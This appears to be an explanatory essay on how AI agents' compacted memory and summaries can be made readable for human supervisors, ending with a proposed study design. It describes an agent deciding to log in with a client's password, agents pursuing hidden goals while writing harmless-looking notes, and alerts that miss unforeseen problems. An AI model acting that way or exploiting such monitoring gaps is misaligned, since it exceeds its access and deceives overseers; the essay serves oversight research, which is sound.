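Anthropic describes its compaction block as "containing the summary", which suggests readable text. A developer can check by printing the block. Developers who want to be certain of getting readable text can write their own summarizer, which Anthropic lists as an option alongside its two built-in ones. This takes more work because they have to write the prompt and replace the old history themselves.

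Users of a finished product often can't see a summary even when the developer can. *Session Compaction*, benbrandt's proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, would have agents report when compaction starts and ends, and would let them show the user the summary they kept. Because showing it would be optional, an agent with an encrypted summary could report only that compaction had taken place.

### Sentences and records for a supervisor

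The form of a readable memory affects what a supervisor can do with it. Sentences convey reasons better, as the developer's message about the $150 credit showed.

Records are better than ordinary notes for continuously monitoring a large memory. If every instruction has its own row with a status and a source, a program can alert the supervisor whenever an instruction's status changes from "active" to "withdrawn" without a message from the user. It can also list every credit above $100 that nobody approved. A model could search the notes for the same problems, but it would make mistakes. If it checked 10,000 harmless notes a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, the supervisor would have 100 false alarms to read each day.

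An alert works only for a problem that someone foresaw. If the agent wrote, "The client is slow to reply, so I'll log in with her password," a person reading it would see the danger at once, but a program that checked only columns for clients, amounts and dates would not raise an alert.

All 12 developers in the MemoSync interviews wanted memory as a structured collection, and nine wanted to open individual entries for more detail. This combination is sensible because a supervisor could use the records to decide where to look, then read the text behind them to learn what happened. But the interviews show only what developers prefer. The later experiment didn't test whether people catch more mistakes with records than with sentences, because its groups differed in much more than the form of the memory.

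### An experiment on catching mistakes

None of these studies tested whether readable memory helps people catch an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. MemoSync's participants built websites with a cooperative agent, and Lita's users only chatted with it.

In a direct test, people would supervise an agent through several sessions of work in which researchers had planted problems. In some runs, the memory would lack an instruction the user had given. In others, it would contain a false statement, or the agent would ignore a correct one. The researchers would also instruct some agents to pursue a hidden goal while writing notes that look harmless, because supervisors most need help in that case. Some runs would have no problem, since otherwise a person who reported a problem in every run would get a perfect score.

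Each participant would receive the original log, a summary, a set of records, or records with links to the log. A control group would see only the agent's actions. Everyone would have the same amount of time, and the memories would have to be too long to read in full in that time. The researchers would measure how many problems people found, how many false alarms they raised, and whether the agent behaved properly after they tried to correct it.

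Such a study would need to be larger than MemoSync's. If 50% of people caught a problem with one form of memory and 70% with another, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five groups, the study would need about 465 people to each supervise one run with a problem, plus more people for the runs without one.
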